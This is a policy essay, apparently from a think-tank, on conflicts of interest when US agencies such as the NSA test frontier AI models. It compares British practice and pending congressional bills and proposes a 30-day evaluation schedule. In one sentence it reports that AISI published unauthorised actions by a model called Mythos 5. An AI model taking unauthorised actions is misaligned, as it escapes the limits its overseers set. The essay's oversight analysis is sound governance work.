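The centres are much less independent of the agencies that want to use the models. Defence sponsors fund them, and the NSA sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Like a Gujarat auditor, a centre could lose future work if it repeatedly gave its sponsor unwelcome results, although an institution with decades of experience is hard to replace. Liu admits that the centres are "not perfectly insulated" but thinks the plan would be a significant improvement. Liu is probably right, because testers outside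 the NSA's chain of command have less to gain from a particular result than the agency's own staff do.

But the plan doesn't address important parts of the conflict. The NSA would still help write the benchmark, and its director would still make the final decision. The centres must "fully disclose their activities to their sponsoring agency", so any new software flaw found during a test would go straight to the Pentagon. Liu doesn't propose a rule for disclosing such flaws or for separating the tests from operational use. The plan also responds to GAO's past criticism of these centres by saying it concerned governance and cost, not technical quality. That isn't very reassuring, because a conflict of interest is a governance problem.

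Liu rejects CAISI partly because its budget is too small for tests within 30 days. But the centres would cost more per year than CAISI's entire funding this year, so Congress could address the same problem by giving that money to CAISI. The centres' clearances and secure computers are a better argument for using them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new federally funded centre under Commerce, which could compete with industry for staff. The centre would have no defence sponsor, but Commerce would have to build it first. In the meantime, the government could assign models at random among the existing centres, excluding the one the NSA sponsors, and send each report to Commerce and CISA at the same time as to the Pentagon.

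### How Britain divides the work

Britain already separates its main AI tester, the AI Security Institute (AISI), from its intelligence agencies. AISI belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, while the National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. AISI can't block a release, and it has no hacking operations that would benefit from a model.

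AISI's findings do reach developers. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found, but none from CAISI. AISI also partners with the NCSC, so they probably share some findings. But it's unclear which unpublished results the NCSC receives, or whether GCHQ's intelligence staff can see them.

In at least one case, AISI seems to have passed access to GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, which presumably got Mythos Preview this way. Anthropic may have agreed to this. People also move between the organisations. A former chief AI officer at GCHQ became AISI's interim director in September 2025. That experience is useful for testing hacking ability, but it could also make AISI more sympathetic to GCHQ's needs.

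Britain has separated the organisations, but their access to the models is still partly linked. An AISI evaluator might know that GCHQ is waiting for a model and could lose it after a bad result. That pressure is weaker than it would be on GCHQ's own staff, and AISI has published unauthorised actions by Mythos 5, which is some evidence that it will report embarrassing results. A simple improvement would be to let AISI share findings with GCHQ but require GCHQ to ask the developer separately for the model.

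### What the bills in Congress would change

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills that would create a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A fourth, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would mainly give CAISI a basis in law. None of the four had become law by 5 December 2026:

| Bill | Who would test models | Power over releases | Status |
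|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | Original introduced on 23 July; revised version now proposed |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Advanced models would need approval before release | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside companies | Commerce Secretary could block a release | Discussion draft |
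| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI, by agreement with developers | None | House Science Committee considered it in late June |

The original FRONTIER Act had sponsors from both parties and set heavier requirements for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte, has not yet joined Representative Lori Trahan's revised version. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act in a statement carried by Targeted News Service.

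The two bills that rely on independent verifiers would keep testing away from the NSA, but they could create a conflict of interest if developers choose and pay their verifiers, as factories in Gujarat once did with their pollution auditors. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have had CAISI license the verifiers and fined developers $1 million per violation. Licensing would exclude incompetent verifiers but wouldn't stop developers from choosing the most lenient one. The White House faces the same problem now, since its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

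The SAFE AI Act has the strongest protection against operational use during a test, though this may be accidental. Its evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone deployed them, even internally. An agency would find it hard to search foreign software from a developer's office with the company's engineers nearby. Don Beyer, one of the bill's sponsors, said in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that the sponsors were still seeking advice on its text. They could therefore add an explicit rule against such use.

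Neither that announcement nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions a limit on how agencies may use the models themselves. Under any of these bills, the NSA could presumably still get an unreleased model through its own agreement with the developer. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed planned a bill on the Pentagon's use of AI, but Axios described it as covering autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, not the separation of testing from use.

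The AI Security and Innovation Act would make CAISI harder to abolish and raise its funding to $20 million. It would also require a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST. But developers could still refuse to share a model, and the NSA would keep its power to designate covered models under the executive order.

Congress is unlikely to settle any of this soon. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Even if the SAFE AI Act passes, most of it would not take effect for another 18 months.

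A mandatory system could also make the NSA's conflict matter more. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) argues that the June order created the benchmark that mandatory testing would need. If Congress based a licensing law on that benchmark, the NSA, which helped write the benchmark, would influence which models could legally be sold.

### A possible 30-day schedule

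The White House could combine several of these rules without waiting for Congress. This schedule assumes that the NSA director has already designated the model and that the developer has agreed to take part. Two evaluators outside the NSA, one of them chosen at random, do the testing:

| Days | Who has the model | Testing | Defence and flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Both evaluators | They record their planned tests, targets and pass marks | No defensive use |
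| 3–12 | Both evaluators, working separately | They run the tests and warn the developer of any urgent danger within a day | They report any new flaw to its maker within seven days |
| 13–14 | Both evaluators | They write their findings, lock them on day 14 and send them to the developer | Reporting continues |
| 15–28 | Evaluators, and defensive teams at CISA and the NSA | Evaluators keep looking for unknown dangers and can add dated notes | Teams search government systems and report flaws within seven days |
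| 29–30 | Evaluators only | They close the record and give the logs to an auditor | Agencies report all remaining flaws by day 30 |
| 31 onwards | Trusted partners | Evaluators publish a summary at the public release | Agencies need a separate agreement for further use |

The equities board could delay a report to a maker, but only if it voted to do so before the seven days ended. Offensive use could not begin until after day 30.

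An adverse finding on day 14 would leave the developer 16 days to add safeguards before the trusted partners got the model. But some of the main tests wouldn't finish in ten days. Evaluators should mark those tests "undetermined", as the Federation of American Scientists proposes, so that nobody mistakes a missing result for a clean one.

The schedule would slow defence considerably. Agencies would search for flaws on 14 days instead of 30. Suppose defenders could otherwise start on day 1 and report their first flaws on day 8. The makers would then have 23 days to prepare before the trusted partners got the model. Under this schedule, the first reports would arrive on day 22, leaving the makers nine days.

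The two-week wait adds little danger in itself, because outsiders without the model would rarely find a given flaw in that time. The lost time matters more after release, when many users still haven't installed a patch. If criminals or foreign governments already have a comparable model, an official outside the NSA should be able to start defensive use early, once the evaluators have locked their findings so far.

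The NSA would probably object most to the ban on offensive use. It would have to wait up to a month before hacking with each new model, and foreign targets might fix flaws it could have exploited in that time. It could still use models it already had, so the loss would depend on how much better the new one was.

The White House could restore the lost defensive time by asking developers for 44 days, but that would exceed the order's limit, and developers would probably resist. An easier compromise would let a separate team start searching the government's own code on day 1 while the evaluators worked, with no contact between the two groups. Makers would get their two weeks back, but the agency would be relying on the model before anyone had finished evaluating it.
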